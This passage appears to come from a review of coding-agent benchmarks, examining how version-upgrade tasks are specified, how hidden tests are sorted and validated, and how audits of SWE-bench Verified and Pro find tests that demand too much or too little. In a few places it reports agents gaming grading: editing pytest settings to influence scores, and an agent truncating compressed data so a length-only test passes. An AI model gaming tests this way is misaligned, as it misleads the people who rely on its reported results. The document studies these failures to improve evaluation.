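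This evidence shows that a lot of difficulty remains, but not that all of it does. Testing that would require giving agents the same tasks with and without the names. The closest comparison is between levels 3 and 4 on the pytest chain, where the extra detail barely changed Claude Opus 4.7's results but greatly improved GPT-5.5's. Those runs included the second attempt, so GPT-5.5 had a chance to correct missing names even at level 3. Its gain therefore probably came more from precise descriptions of behaviour than from names.

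Names also reveal part of the design. The parameters of `MedianErrorEvaluator` include `paired_improvement_evaluator` and `warm_up_trials`. From these names alone, an agent can tell that the class builds on another evaluator and ignores some early trials. Optuna's maintainers had to decide this themselves. Choosing a convenient interface that can last for years is a large part of maintaining a library, and an agent in RoadmapBench rarely has to do it.

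A precise specification also removes the work of interpretation. Agents in SWE-EVO receive release notes, and Le and colleagues used a model to classify their failures. The model attributed more than 60% of GPT-5's failures to misreading or ignoring instructions. In RoadmapBench, misunderstood requirements account for 5.9% of failed subtasks across all models. The two studies used different agents, tasks and categories, and Le and colleagues didn't check their labels against human judgments. Still, a difference this large suggests that detailed specifications shift the difficulty from working out what to build to building it correctly.

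Premise 4 therefore seems true of programming but not of maintenance as a whole. A benchmark that names the interface can test whether an agent can implement a design, but not whether it can produce a good one. Leaving out the names wouldn't solve this, because the hidden tests would still accept only the maintainers' choices. To test design, builders would need people or models to review the agent's interface, or tests that can adapt to it.

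### Should builders divide the work?

RoadmapBench also divides the upgrade into parts that are described and tested separately. This may remove some of the planning that makes implementing a release harder than resolving a single issue.

Le and colleagues chose not to divide a release into separate pull requests because they didn't want the task to resemble a series of single-issue repairs. The agent can divide the work as it likes, and only the final code counts. They say a sequence of pull requests would give the agent cleaner guidance along the way, and they consider such a version useful for future work.

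The two benchmarks are less different than this suggests. The dvc release note in SWE-EVO is already a list of eight items, most of them with a linked issue, and RoadmapBench's agents receive all the parts at once and can do them in any order. The main differences are that RoadmapBench specifies each part more fully and leaves out some of the smaller changes.

Even with a breakdown of the task, the agent still has some planning to do. RoadmapBench's task for version 4.0.0 of MikroORM, a TypeScript database library, asks for seven decorators, labels that programmers attach to classes and properties. Claude Opus 4.6 had a clear list of what to build but failed to prioritise the work. It used all 249 of its steps reorganising folders and counting files, and never started on a decorator.

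Breaking a task into parts probably removes less of the planning when the parts are closely related. Before building FEATUREARC, Wang and colleagues tried splitting a single feature request into stages, but the stages behaved largely like independent tasks. They switched to stages recovered from a project's history, in which each extension builds on earlier code. The five parts of the Optuna task are more like the stages in the first attempt. An agent can add `is_exhausted` without touching the journal storage, so it has little left to coordinate once it has the list of parts. If several parts changed the same classes, the agent would still have to find a design that suited them all.

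None of the three version-upgrade benchmarks directly tests the effect of breaking the requirements into parts. Builders could test it by giving agents the same requirements in two forms, as separate parts and as continuous text in a different order, and using the same hidden tests for both. If scores were similar, the breakdown would still be worth supplying because it lets builders see which parts of a release an agent completed.

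## The next release's tests as the judge

A benchmark builder who wants to grade attempts with the target release's own tests must first separate the tests that detect the new behaviour from those that only check that old features still work.

### Sorting the tests

The method in *SWE-CHAIN* is to run the target release's whole test suite twice, once on the maintainers' old code and once on their new code. Call the suite Q, and write r(q, c) for the result of test q on code c. The result is "pass", "fail" if the test ran but its check did not hold, or "error" if something stopped the test before it could check anything. This gives two sets:

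- Upgrade-related tests: U = {q ∈ Q : r(q, old) ∈ {fail, error} and r(q, new) = pass}
- Pass-to-pass tests: P = {q ∈ Q : r(q, old) = pass and r(q, new) = pass}

Le and colleagues use the same rule for SWE-EVO and call the tests in U fail-to-pass tests.

To see what the rule does well and badly, suppose that a library downloads files. Version 2.0 adds a function called `fetch_all`, which downloads several files at once. It also cuts the default timeout (how long the library waits for a reply) from 30 seconds to 10. The new test suite has six tests. Tests 1 and 6 share a file that begins by importing `fetch_all`.

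| Test | What it checks | On version 1.0 | On version 2.0 | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `fetch_all` downloads three files | error | pass | U |
| 2 | `fetch` downloads one file | pass | pass | P |
| 3 | The default timeout is 10 seconds | fail | pass | U |
| 4 | `fetch` works with a server that the container can't reach | fail | fail | Neither |
| 5 | A progress bar updates within a tenth of a second, which depends on how busy the machine is | fail | pass | U |
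| 6 | `fetch` rejects a malformed address, as it always has | error | pass | U |

The rule puts four tests in U, but only tests 1 and 3 check anything that changed in version 2.0. It correctly drops test 4, since no agent could pass it in this container, but the benchmark then has no test for the feature that test 4 covers.

Test 5 is in U by luck. If it passes half the time on either version, it has a one-in-four chance of landing in U and the same chance of landing in P. Either way, a perfect solution would fail it half the time. Tests that fail only occasionally are harder to detect. One that passes 90% of the time has an 81% chance of landing in P, and a builder who runs it five more times has a 59% chance of seeing it pass every time.

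Rare failures matter because the suites are large. SWE-EVO tasks average 874 tests. If each test failed at random once in a thousand runs, a perfect solution would pass them all only 42% of the time.

Test 3 is a rewritten version of a test in version 1.0's suite, which checked that the default timeout was 30 seconds. The maintainers rewrote it when they changed the default. The old test passes on version 1.0 and fails on version 2.0, so a benchmark that kept it would penalise agents for following the specification. Taking Q from the target release solves this problem, because the maintainers have already removed or rewritten such tests.

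Developers often make these edits. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) presents DEPBENCH, a benchmark of 203 tasks in which an agent adapts a program to a new version of a library it uses. In 142 of the tasks (70%), the developers changed tests to correct expectations about existing behaviour, and in 39 (19%) they deleted tests.

However, maintainers sometimes delete a test for another reason, for example because it is slow, and the behaviour it checked then goes untested. A builder could recover some of these tests by also running the source release's suite on the target code and keeping the tests that still pass.

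### When one missing name stops a whole file

Test 6 checks old behaviour, but the rule counts it as a test of new behaviour. The test file imports `fetch_all`, which version 1.0 doesn't have, so the file can't load on that version and every test in it gives an error.

This distorts measures of partial progress in two ways. An agent can pass test 6 by adding an empty function called `fetch_all`. And if the agent breaks the address check, its failure on test 6 looks like an unfinished feature, even though the agent has damaged an old one. Neither problem matters if an attempt must pass every test in both sets.

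SWE-EVO's figures suggest that the problem can be large. Its tasks average 81.4 fail-to-pass tests, but one task has 2,774, about 71% of the benchmark's total. The other 47 tasks average about 24. No reference patch changes more than 4,113 lines, so one release is unlikely to have introduced 2,774 separate behaviours. Tests that repeat one check on many inputs could explain part of the number, but it is more likely that the old code lacked something much of the suite needs to load.

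*SWE-CHAIN* uses the same test procedure to sort the tests and to grade the agents, so its placeholders help here. A placeholder for `fetch_all` would let test 6 run on version 1.0, where it would pass and correctly go into P. Test 1 would still fail, because a placeholder doesn't download anything.

Placeholders replace only the names that test files import, so they can't repair a package that fails to load. This happened when GPT-5.4 attempted Falcon 1.3.0 in RoadmapBench. The agent wrote `import falcon.routing.converters` in a file that Python reads while it is still loading `falcon`. `falcon.routing` wasn't defined yet, so Python stopped, and the test program found no tests to run. The relative form `from . import converters` would have worked. The classifier that Xu and colleagues used attributed 15.8% of all failed subtasks to this kind of failure, in which one error in shared code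 stops several subtasks from building.

*SWE-CHAIN* allows agents a second attempt, which raised the average share of upgrade tests passed by only about 5 percentage points. Precision, which falls when an agent breaks working tests, rose more, from 54.0% to 65.4%. Many of the old features that seemed broken after the first attempt therefore probably worked, or nearly worked, but failed their tests because some code would not load.

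In compiled languages, a missing name can stop even more tests from running, because one bad reference may keep a whole package's tests from compiling.

### Tests that pass too early

Some tests for a new feature pass before anyone has built it. One part of RoadmapBench's task for Optuna 3.2.0 asks for a new setting, `restart_strategy="bipop"`, for one of the library's search algorithms. The model Seed-2.0-Pro wrote none of the feature and left a comment saying it was still to be done, but one of the 17 tests for this part still passed.

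The remaining test gives the algorithm a meaningless setting such as `"foo"` and checks that Optuna rejects it. The source release doesn't support `"bipop"`, but it rejects `"foo"` as well, so the test would also have passed there. It therefore belongs in P, and passing it doesn't show whether the feature exists. It still has some use, because it would catch an agent that made Optuna accept any setting.

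If a builder had collected tests by topic and given credit for each one, this agent would have earned 1/17 of the marks for a comment. Xu and colleagues avoid this by counting a part only if all its tests pass. Running every test on the source release would also reveal this problem and similar ones, such as a test that only checks that a call doesn't crash.

The rule does not detect the opposite problem, a change that has no test in U. In the 19% of SWE-EVO tasks with a single fail-to-pass test, an agent could ignore most of a long release note and still solve the task, as long as it broke nothing. A suite can have hundreds of tests in P and still check very little of the upgrade. To find these gaps, the builder has to match each requirement with the tests that check it.

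### Three ways to use the maintainers' tests

The simplest approach is to use the next release's tests unchanged, as Le and colleagues do in SWE-EVO. This takes little work and prevents the benchmark's builders from making the tests harder or easier. It also keeps every check the maintainers wrote, including checks on private names and other details that never appear in release notes.

*SWE-CHAIN* keeps the content of the maintainers' tests but changes how they run. Besides inserting placeholders, it overrides the pytest configuration, partly because an agent could otherwise edit those settings to influence its grading.

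Chains also complicate the definition of old behaviour, because the agent's own earlier code may lack features that the maintainers' version has. *SWE-CHAIN* therefore determines U from the maintainers' code but compares every other test with the agent's previous version. If a test passed with that version and fails now, the agent has broken something. If it failed both times, it doesn't count in any of the three main measures.

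If an agent skips `fetch_all` in the upgrade to version 2.0, it fails test 1 in that step. In the upgrade to version 2.1, test 1 is no longer new, so the agent's score is the same whether or not it adds the missing function. This seems fair, because otherwise one early omission would count against the agent in every later step. But it also means that later scores don't show how far the agent's code has fallen behind the real release.

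The maintainers' new code may itself fail some tests outside U, such as test 4. If the agent's previous version happened to pass one of these tests and its current version fails it, the comparison unfairly counts that failure against the agent. The effect should be small, since the benchmark accepts only releases that pass nearly all their own tests.

RoadmapBench edits the tests to fit the roadmap and sorts them into groups, one for each part of the upgrade. The groups are small compared with a full test suite. Xu and colleagues describe three parts, each from a different task, that have 7, 17 and 43 tests.

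Editing the tests lets the builders remove checks unrelated to the specification, but it takes much more work, and every edit can introduce a mistake. It probably also protects old features less well, because the published procedure doesn't include a separate run of the project's remaining tests. An agent that damaged a feature unrelated to any part might not be penalized.

### What a passing reference patch shows

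All three benchmarks run their tests on the maintainers' solution. To see what this proves, let S be the set of all programs that satisfy the specification, and T the set of all programs that pass the tests. Ideally the two sets would be the same. There are two ways to fall short:

- Some program is in S but not in T. The tests reject a correct solution.
- Some program is in T but not in S. The tests accept a faulty one.

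Running the tests on the reference patch shows that one program is in T. This means the tests load, the container has the libraries they need, and an agent could in principle pass. Running them on the source release shows that one program, the unchanged old code, is outside T.

Neither run shows much about how the tests would treat other programs an agent might write. Suppose that test 1 calls `fetch_all(addresses, workers=4)` and the specification doesn't mention `workers`. The maintainers' code passes because they chose that name. If an agent wrote a function that worked just as well but called the parameter `threads`, it would fail. Running the reference patch more times would never reveal the problem.

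The reference patch may not even be in S, because the specification can be wrong while the patch and the tests are fine. For example, the Optuna roadmap gives a faulty rule for `best_trial`, which the maintainers' code rightly doesn't follow.

The check also proves less when the builders adjust both the reference patch and the tests. Xu and colleagues refine the reference patch until it passes the adapted tests. This is a reasonable way to get a working task, but it guarantees that the patch and the tests will agree. In SWE-EVO, the maintainers wrote the patch and the tests together, so a pass mainly shows that the environment works.

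### Tests written without seeing a solution

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, separate the tests from the solution altogether. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks from 34 repositories. The tasks start from feature requests that users have posted publicly, and an agent develops one feature over two to eight stages. AI agents write both the tests and the reference solution, and people review them:

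1. Write a "contract" that states what a user does, what must and must not happen, and what the programmer is free to choose. Then freeze it.
2. Have one agent write the tests from the contract, before any reference solution exists.
3. Run these tests on later versions of the real project. If one of them already does everything the contract asks, discard the task, because a model may have seen the solution.
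4. Have a second agent write a reference solution from the same contract, without access to the tests. By default, it comes from a different model family.
5. Run the tests on the solution at every stage. The tests for a new requirement must fail on the previous stage's code and pass on the current stage and all later ones. The project's existing tests must pass throughout.
6. Have human reviewers run each stage and check that every assertion follows from the contract.

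The reference solution here was written from the contract alone, so if it passes the tests, the contract must contain enough information to pass them. A maintainer's patch, as used in the other benchmarks, can't show this because the maintainer may have known more than the contract states.

Some of the final agreement between the tests and the solution comes from repairs, because when the two disagree at first, the builders work out which is at fault, correct it and run the check again. Two language models may also make the same unstated assumption, even if they come from different families. The agents being evaluated read user requests written from the contract, and those requests may leave out something the contract includes.

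For some candidates, Feng and colleagues also ran the tests on valid alternative solutions and on deliberately faulty ones. This checks for both ways in which S and T can differ, since a valid solution that fails shows that the tests are too strict, and a faulty one that passes shows that they are too weak. Doing this for every task would take a lot of work, but even one alternative solution can reveal that the tests reject valid work, which the reference patch can't.

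Independent tests also cover few cases. FeatureLoop has 431 acceptance checks, with a median of five per task, and 120 of its 209 groups of requirements have only one check. By the final stage, a task averages about 402 lines of tests for a solution that changes about 338 lines, so the tests are comparable in size to the feature. A mature project's test suite covers special cases that its maintainers learned about from years of bug reports, and a test author working from a short contract is unlikely to think of most of them.

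| Source of the tests | Independence from the solution | Coverage | Cost to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' tests, unchanged (SWE-EVO) | Low: the maintainers wrote both | Everything the project tests, including internal details | Low: two runs of the suite |
| Maintainers' tests with placeholders and a new configuration (*SWE-CHAIN*) | Low, for the same reason | As above, with fewer tests lost to missing names | Moderate: special plugins, then two runs per upgrade |
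| Maintainers' tests, edited and grouped (RoadmapBench) | Low, though builders can remove references to internal details | The parts of the release that the builders selected | High: edits and review for each task |
| New tests written from a contract (FeatureLoop) | High | Often one check per requirement, plus the project's old tests | Very high: two separate authors and human review |

The third step would rule out every version-upgrade task, since the target release is a later version that does everything required. But a builder could still use the other steps. Someone who had read only the specification could write a few tests for each requirement, and the builder could run them on the target release. Any failure would mean that the maintainers' code, the specification or the new test was wrong, and it would be worth finding out which. The maintainers' own tests could then add broader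 coverage.

### A check with four states

Luo and colleagues get more information from existing code by running it in four combinations. They start with merged pull requests opened by bots that update a project's libraries, and keep those in which a person also had to change the code or tests. They then split each pull request into three patches: *m* changes the list of libraries and their versions, *c* is the developers' repair of the program, and *t* contains the changed tests and their supporting files. With *b* for the code before the upgrade, a task has to give these results:

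| Code | Required result | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | pass | A project that was already broken |
| *b* + *m* + *t* | fail | An upgrade that needs no repair |
| *b* + *m* + *c* + *t* | pass | A repair that doesn't work |
| *b* + *c* + *t* | fail | A repair that passes the tests without the library upgrade |

The two middle rows resemble the usual check before and after the reference patch, but the last row is unusual. In one task, the project js-wacz moves from version 8.1.0 of the file-finding library glob to version 10.3.3, and its code has to call `globSync` instead of `glob.sync`. The repaired code doesn't work with the old library, so the repair is specific to the upgrade.

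By contrast, Luo and colleagues found a task in an earlier benchmark, BeyondSWE, that was labelled "dependency migration" although its pull request reorganised a program's multiple-choice evaluation and fixed its scoring. That repair would probably have worked with the old library too, in which case the last row would have excluded it. Across the whole selection process, 203 of 4,660 candidate pull requests (4.4%) became tasks.

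The check has a weakness, because a run counts as a "fail" if anything in it fails. Luo and colleagues motivate the check with a project that raises its own version number in the same pull request and tests for the new number. An agent could adapt the program perfectly and still fail that test. Yet the task could satisfy all four rows, as long as one other test needed the new library. Applying the last row to each test separately would solve this. The version-number test would pass on *b* + *c* + *t*, showing that it is unrelated to the library.

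The four states also don't show that the tests are thorough. In 47 of the tasks, the developers changed only test data or setup code, not assertions. The best-performing agent, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, solved 34 of these (72%), but only 66 of the other 156 (42%). The 47 upgrades may be easier, or their tests may miss incomplete repairs.

A version-upgrade task usually has no separate library patch to leave out, but its builder could leave out one part of the reference patch. For the five-part Optuna 4.0.0 task, the builder would remove the maintainers' code for one part at a time and run all the tests. The tests for the missing part should fail, and those for the other four should pass. If the missing part's tests still passed, they would be too weak to detect its absence. If another part's tests failed, either the two parts depend on each other or a test is in the wrong group. FeatureLoop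 similarly checks each stage against the one before. Removing parts this way would be harder for releases whose changes overlap in the same functions, because the builder could not separate them cleanly.

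## When tests and specification disagree

People usually read a benchmark score as a statement about ability. If an agent solves 39% of the tasks, they conclude that it could make those changes and couldn't make the others. This conclusion is safe only if four premises hold for each task:

1. The tests check the change that the specification describes.
2. The specification states or clearly implies everything the tests check.
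3. Every correct solution passes.
4. Every wrong solution fails.

Readers of the score rely on the last two conditions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid task by these two alone. Builders try to meet them by meeting the first two, which aren't enough by themselves. A correct program may still fail because the grader crashes, even if the specification states everything the tests check. Tests that all concern the change may exercise only half of it.

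### When the grading setup decides the result

Dan and colleagues examined the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which come from 11 repositories. Each task has a problem statement, a list of requirements and an interface description. The team used automated audits and 23 contracted engineers to look for faults. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the set, and released the remaining 642 as a new version.

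In 247 of these 480 tasks, the main fault was in the grading setup or the container. Sixteen of the discarded tasks listed a whole test file among the tests an attempt must pass, so a correct solution would fail if any unrelated test in that file failed. In another discarded task, a test was skipped because the image lacked a program it needed, and the grader counted the skip as a failure.

A task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, had a less obvious fault. Every correct solution had to update an example configuration file, but the hidden tests also came with changes to that file. The old grader couldn't apply those changes on top of the agent's, so it failed the attempt without running the tests. Such clashes caused 44 failed runs across two models. A release usually changes many more such files than a single fix does, so builders of version-upgrade tasks should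 expect clashes too.

The 66% is the share of tasks that needed repairs, and not all 247 of them necessarily gave wrong results or had unfair tests. Most of the repairs changed only grading files, for example to run one package's tests instead of the whole repository's, which could run out of time or memory.

### Narrow tests and wide tests

OpenAI's February 2026 report is the best-known evidence that tests can require more than the specification states. OpenAI took the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely hard or impossible to solve.

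In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were "narrow", meaning they enforced one way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, they were "wide", meaning they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

One narrow test comes from pylint. The issue is a request for pyreverse, pylint's tool for drawing diagrams of a program, to read Python's type hints, and it includes an example of the desired output. The test file begins by importing `get_annotation`, a function the contributor wrote as part of the fix. The issue doesn't mention this function, and an agent could produce the right diagrams without it. But the import would then fail, and no test in the file would run.

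The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, where one pull request fixed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

Similar faults occur in version-upgrade tasks. The pylint test resembles the Optuna test file that imports a private constant. The same problem as in the SymPy case arises when a release note omits a change that the new tests cover.

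The two faults need different repairs. A builder can fix the SymPy task by adding the two missing issues to the description, which makes the task larger but fair. Adding `get_annotation` to the pylint description would make that task fair too, but it would reveal part of the contributor's design, so changing the test is probably better.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. Unfair tests are one reason models fail, so a sample chosen this way will contain a higher proportion of them than the benchmark as a whole. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of all 500. That is a minimum, because this audit didn't cover the other 362.

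OpenAI had already screened these 500 tasks for the same faults. In that screening, reviewers marked 61.1% of the sampled SWE-bench tasks as having tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% as having underspecified descriptions (quoted in Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026, *Multi-step SWE*). Three engineers reviewed each task, and the screening evidently removed many bad ones, but at least a sixth of the tasks that passed were still faulty.

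### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the audit's two stages. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews.

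In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times with access to the repository and a working environment, and a researcher made the final decision. The result was 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. Tasks that the filter missed count as sound, so the true share could be higher.

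The investigating agents could read nearby code, just as an agent attempting the task can. A detail missing from the specification therefore isn't a fault if the project's existing conventions settle it.

OpenAI also renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second change moves the fault from the tests to the instructions. This seems reasonable, since SymPy's tests are good tests of the pull request and are too wide only for a description that covers a third of it. OpenAI also added categories for misleading prompts and for low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass.

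Models can pass some broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 66% of the tasks are sound, but the best models passed 80.3%, so they must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark. Tests with low coverage, lucky guesses and memorized solutions could all explain this.

Dan and colleagues went further and repaired the instructions. If a hidden test checks a behaviour that the reference patch adds, their rule was that the instructions must state the behaviour but not how the patch implements it. They found 141 tasks whose main fault was that the instructions omitted something the tests required, and 15 whose instructions contradicted the tests, together 21% of the benchmark. They repaired 129 of these 156 tasks and discarded the other 27, for example when a test checked incidental details of the reference patch's code.

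One repaired task is to scan the applications installed on a Mac. For applications with no readable name, two agent setups followed the instructions and used the folder's name, `Sample.app`. The test requires `Sample`, because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending. Once the instructions specified this, all five systems that attempted the task solved it, although no earlier setup had. In a group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every earlier setup had failed 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. In many of these tasks, the obstacle had evidently been the missing information rather than the programming.

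To check a repair, the team gave the edited instructions to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch. They accepted the edit only if this engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Unlike running the reference patch, this check can give direct evidence that the instructions contain enough information.

The best system now solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks, but the instructions may still be incomplete. The original fixes are public and older than the models, so the models may have memorized details that the instructions omit.

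### Regrading solutions that failed

Reading the tests and specification can show that a test is stricter than the specification, but not that it has rejected a correct solution. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for correct solutions among attempts that had failed the tests.

Aggarwal and Hu first had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's specification and tests. The models judged whether every correct fix would pass if it were written by a competent developer who knew the repository but had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Each model gave a score from 1 to 4, where 3 means that the tests accept only one of several valid choices and 4 means that they check how the fix was written. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models scored it 3 or higher.

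In one flagged task, an agent must stop a Django form field for dates from crashing when somebody enters an enormous year. The issue doesn't specify what the field should return instead, but the test requires exactly `"0-0-0"`. An agent that stopped the crash by returning the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu measured the models' accuracy on tasks that earlier human reviews and agent results had sorted. The models flagged 100 of 112 tasks known to have overspecified tests (89%) and four of 94 known to be fine (4%). These were clear cases, so the error rate on borderline tasks is probably higher. Across the full benchmarks, the models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro.

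On Verified, the 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The gap could arise because the tests reject correct work, but the flagged tasks might also be harder.

Aggarwal and Hu therefore regraded failed attempts with looser tests. From the flagged tasks, they collected 2,186 solutions that had failed only the tests of new behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests to remove requirements that the specification does not impose. The edited tests still had to fail on the unfixed program, pass on the reference patch and accept the solutions that had passed before. With these tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 solutions (61%) passed.

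Loosening a test lets more solutions pass, including wrong ones. In one case, the edited test accepts any absolute path containing "pylint", so `/tmp/pylint` would pass although nothing in the issue supports it. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of 417 failed solutions, 120 (29%) then passed, most of them from five tasks. They inspected some of these solutions and found that in four of the five tasks, the solutions really had missed a related case.

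So loosening a fair test also lets some faulty solutions pass, and they make up an unknown part of the 61%. The difference was sharper when Aggarwal and Hu left out the judges' findings and allowed the model to leave tests unchanged. Then 49% of solutions to flagged tasks passed, and none of the others did, because the model changed no tests for unflagged tasks. But the same model had been one of the judges, so this result is not fully independent of their flags.

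If all 1,331 solutions were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of these submissions would change rank. The true gain is probably smaller, but still enough to make close rankings unreliable.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, reached a compatible result without running any tests. An agent read the issue and the old code for each task and wrote a checklist, and a model used the checklists to score 7,291 solutions. Within a task, the score usually ranked solutions that had passed the tests above those that had failed. The researchers traced some disagreements to tests that didn't match the task, and others to faults that a reader of the code can miss.

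### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Tasks examined | What counts as faulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | A serious fault in the tests or description | 59.4% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | All 731 by filter, 286 in detail | A serious fault, including weak tests | 27.4% (agents), 34.1% (engineers) |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | All 731 | Any repair or removal specific to the task | 66%, or 21% for unstated or contradictory demands |
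| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-bench Verified | All 500 | One test that would reject a reasonable solution | 23% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-bench Pro | All 731 | The same | 35% |

Much of the difference between the audits' figures comes from what each audit counted. The highest figure, 66%, includes repairs to grading scripts, and the 59.4% figure covers only hard tasks. For SWE-bench Verified as a whole, the estimates are at least 16% and about 23%. For SWE-bench Pro, the figures for unstated or contradictory requirements are 21% and 35%.

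The difference for SWE-bench Pro could easily come from how the reviewers decided what to flag. The two models couldn't see the repository, so they may have flagged details that its existing code settles. They also flagged a task if a single check could reject a reasonable solution, even a solution few developers would write. The contracted engineers could see the code, and they rejected some of the flags from automated audits. It seems safe to say only that roughly a fifth to a third of the tasks in both benchmarks have tests that require more than the instructions specify.

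### Tests that demand too little

Wrong solutions can also pass the tests. For 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, low coverage was the fault that engineers in OpenAI's audit chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. Dan and colleagues found 34 tasks (5%) whose main fault was insufficient tests. In one, the tests for a new cache checked only failure cases, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. The team discarded 33 of the 34 tasks because they had decided not to write new tests.

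These reviewers were judging tasks. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, examined individual solutions that had passed, which can reveal gaps that nobody would notice by reading the tests. For each solution, an AI agent works as follows:

1. Make three copies of the program: one with the agent's solution, one with the reference patch and one with neither.
2. Split the task description into separate requirements, and note which of them the existing tests cover.
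3. Search the solution for likely violations, such as branches that the tests never run or answers written directly into the code.
4. Write a test for each suspected violation. It must fail on the solution and pass on the reference patch.
5. Have a second agent compare the new test with the task description, and reject it if the description doesn't ask for that behaviour.

Yao and colleagues count a solution as refuted if it fails any accepted test. Checking the tests against the reference patch protects against wrong expectations, and comparing them with the description protects against tests that merely copy the patch's choices.

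| Benchmark | Solutions that passed | Refuted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

DeepSWE, a set of long tasks with specially written tests, accounts for 80% of the refuted solutions. Without it, the overall share would be 19%.

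In one DeepSWE task, the agent had to let programs assign values to part of an array in reverse order. Its code overwrote the array while still reading from it, so reversing an array in place gave the wrong result. The official tests did not expose this because they assigned only separate lists. In another task, a test checked that compressed data was smaller than before. The agent's code cut off the last byte, which made the data shorter but invalid, and the test compared only the lengths. The first fault is an oversight, but the second looks like an attempt to satisfy the test.

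The refutations are stronger evidence than a model's opinion because they come with tests that anyone can run. But a model still decides whether the description requires the tested behaviour, which can be hard to determine. Yao and colleagues also tried a smaller audit that examines a few solutions per task and reuses the resulting tests on the others. It refuted 1,863 solutions on three of the benchmarks, but only 49% of these refutations matched the full audit's verdicts. They attribute the disagreement mainly to descriptions that leave it unclear whether a behaviour is required.

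Removing the refuted solutions lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The lower figure isn't a corrected estimate of the agents' ability, because the method removes undeserved passes but doesn't correct undeserved failures. It assumes that a benchmark's own tests never require anything the description doesn't, which the other audits contradict for both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

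On Verified, the two kinds of error may be similar in size. Relaxed tests would raise the top submissions' scores by at most about 7 to 12 percentage points, while Yao and colleagues lowered a different system's score by 6. But the errors affect different tasks, and agents that guess well or write code to fit the tests may gain more than others, so the ranking could be wrong even if scores are about right on average.

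### How far this applies to releases

The changes in these audits are smaller than most releases. According to figures from Xu and colleagues, the reference solution in SWE-bench Pro is about 107 lines long, roughly three times as long as in SWE-bench Verified but a small fraction of the length in RoadmapBench.

Although SWE-bench Pro has more detailed instructions than Verified, both kinds of fault are more common in it. This could be because larger changes offer more opportunities for mismatch, but the two benchmarks also use different projects and languages. The real difference may be smaller, because Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-bench Pro tasks known to be fine and so couldn't measure how often such tasks were wrongly flagged.

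Task size could matter so much because each added test is another chance to require something the specification doesn't state. If each test of new behaviour has an independent probability *p* of doing so, a task with *n* such tests has at least one unstated requirement with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 80 tests, roughly the SWE-EVO average that Le and colleagues report, and a *p* of just 1%, 55% of tasks would contain an unstated requirement.

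This result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Tasks with at least one unstated demand |
|---|---|
| 80 independent tests, 1% each | 55% |
| 24 independent tests, 1% each | 21% |
| 80 tests in 16 groups of five that share any unstated demand, 1% per group | 15% |
| 80 independent tests, 0.1% each | 8% |

The second row is closer to a normal SWE-EVO task, because one exceptionally large task inflates the average. The third row is also realistic in that a single unstated requirement is likely to affect several tests, since tests of the same feature often depend on the same name or default value. The 1% is an assumption, because the audits count faulty tasks rather than faulty tests.

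An unstated demand doesn't always make an agent fail, either. If an agent guessed correctly half the time, the 55% in the first row would fall to 33%. Some demands are much easier to guess. In the four known-fine tasks that the two models wrongly flagged, the tests did contain unstated choices, but nearly all the top submissions had made the same choices.

The risk also depends on how the builders write the specification. In RoadmapBench, reviewers compare each part's requirements with its tests, and the builders can edit either. This should remove many mismatches, but the builders' later trial runs still led them to repair 45 of the 115 tasks.

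*SWE-CHAIN* does nearly the opposite. Its prompt forbids the model that writes the specification to derive requirements from test changes or include exact messages, because either could give away the tests. But the maintainers' tests still apply, including any that compare messages. Each rule is sensible, but together they make it almost certain that the tests will require something the specification doesn't state. GPT-5.5 did better on the pytest chain when the wording was more precise, which suggests that missing information was part of its difficulty.

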